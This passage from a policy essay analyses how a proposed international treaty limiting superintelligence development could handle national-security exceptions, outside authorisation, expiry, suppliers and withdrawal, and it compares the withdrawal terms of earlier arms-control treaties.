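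Drafters can't remove the demand for a forbidden use, but they can make a security claim harder to win. The widest loophole is a clause that exempts all national security activity. The draft treaty has no such clause, and its ban covers everything within a member's borders, including government projects. Major powers may refuse to sign a text like that, as the United States refused to sign the landmine treaty. A narrow, listed exception is a better concession than a blanket exemption. For example, a treaty on autonomous weapons could explicitly exempt systems that shoot down incoming missiles, as the laser protocol protected rangefinders.

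Someone other than the body using the technology should authorise any exception. A judge can do this for surveillance and most hacking operations, with a short deadline for approval when an operation has to start in an emergency. No outsider can approve each shot a weapon fires, but a review board could approve in advance the weapon's design and the places where an army may use it. Outside approval can still become a formality. The American court that authorises foreign intelligence surveillance refused only about a dozen of more than 30,000 requests between 1979 and 2012, although its judges also sent some back for changes.

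Outsiders could not have noticed that pattern without published figures, so drafters could require each government to publish how many exceptions it requested, granted and refused every year, without describing the operations. Counts have exposed other waivers. For example, a congressman released records showing that officials had licensed almost 880,000 AI chips for China. Counts omit uses that an agency never classifies as exceptions, so they work best where an auditor can also inspect the agency's logs.

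Expiry dates suit exceptions better than bans. If an exception lapses after 90 days, its user has to argue for it again, provided somebody else decides on the renewal. But an expiry date on a ban gives its opponents time to prepare for its end. Finke (2026) warns in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that developers who expected a limit to end could spend its last years getting ready to race. Finke still recommends a five-year term, because a permanent limit would also give up AI's benefits. Meanwhile, a new organisation would work out when it is safe to relax the limit. If members couldn't agree on the organisation's conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

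The rules must also cover suppliers. A government forbidden to build a surveillance system could buy the results from a company or an ally, so the text should forbid requesting or accepting such results, as Berkeley's ordinance does for face searches. The draft treaty bars members from funding, hosting, teaching or supplying forbidden research. This provision is meant to cover cases such as a company in one country that hires someone in a second to run chips in a third.

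The draft treaty also creates its own security exception. Under Article XII, a member with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence may sabotage or bomb the facilities as a last resort. The member makes that judgement itself, and a council initially made up of the United States and China reviews it afterwards. Other members promise not to treat a measured attack as aggression. The clause has conditions, including a ban on annexing territory, but past exceptions have spread furthest when the user of force decided first, as the member does here.

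A treaty's exit rules determine what happens when a government rejects every other limit. The notice required for withdrawal has varied widely among the earlier treaties Finke compares.

| Agreement | Notice and conditions | Who has left |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years, after a minimum term of about 14 years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty lapsed |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Three months | Nobody |
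| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | The United States in 2002, citing missile threats from terrorists and hostile states |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Twelve months, and no exit during a war | Nobody, but no nuclear power has joined |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | Twelve months, during which the leaver gives up its large chip clusters | Not in force |
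| Finke's proposal | Four months | Not in force |

Finke chose a four-month notice period because a company has built a large AI data centre in about that time. If a country outside the agreement began building one, members could leave soon enough to stay ahead. A short notice period also removes the reason to leave early as a precaution, as Finland and its neighbours did with the landmine ban. But the remaining members would have only four months to respond to a departing country that still had all its chips.

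The draft treaty deals with that by requiring a country to hand over or disable its chips before it leaves. This would remove most of the reward for leaving, but a government that believes its supreme interests are at stake is unlikely to comply. The draft would then leave other members only sanctions or an attack under Article XII. They might threaten a small country with an attack, but they could hardly make that threat credible to the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons and the most advanced AI.
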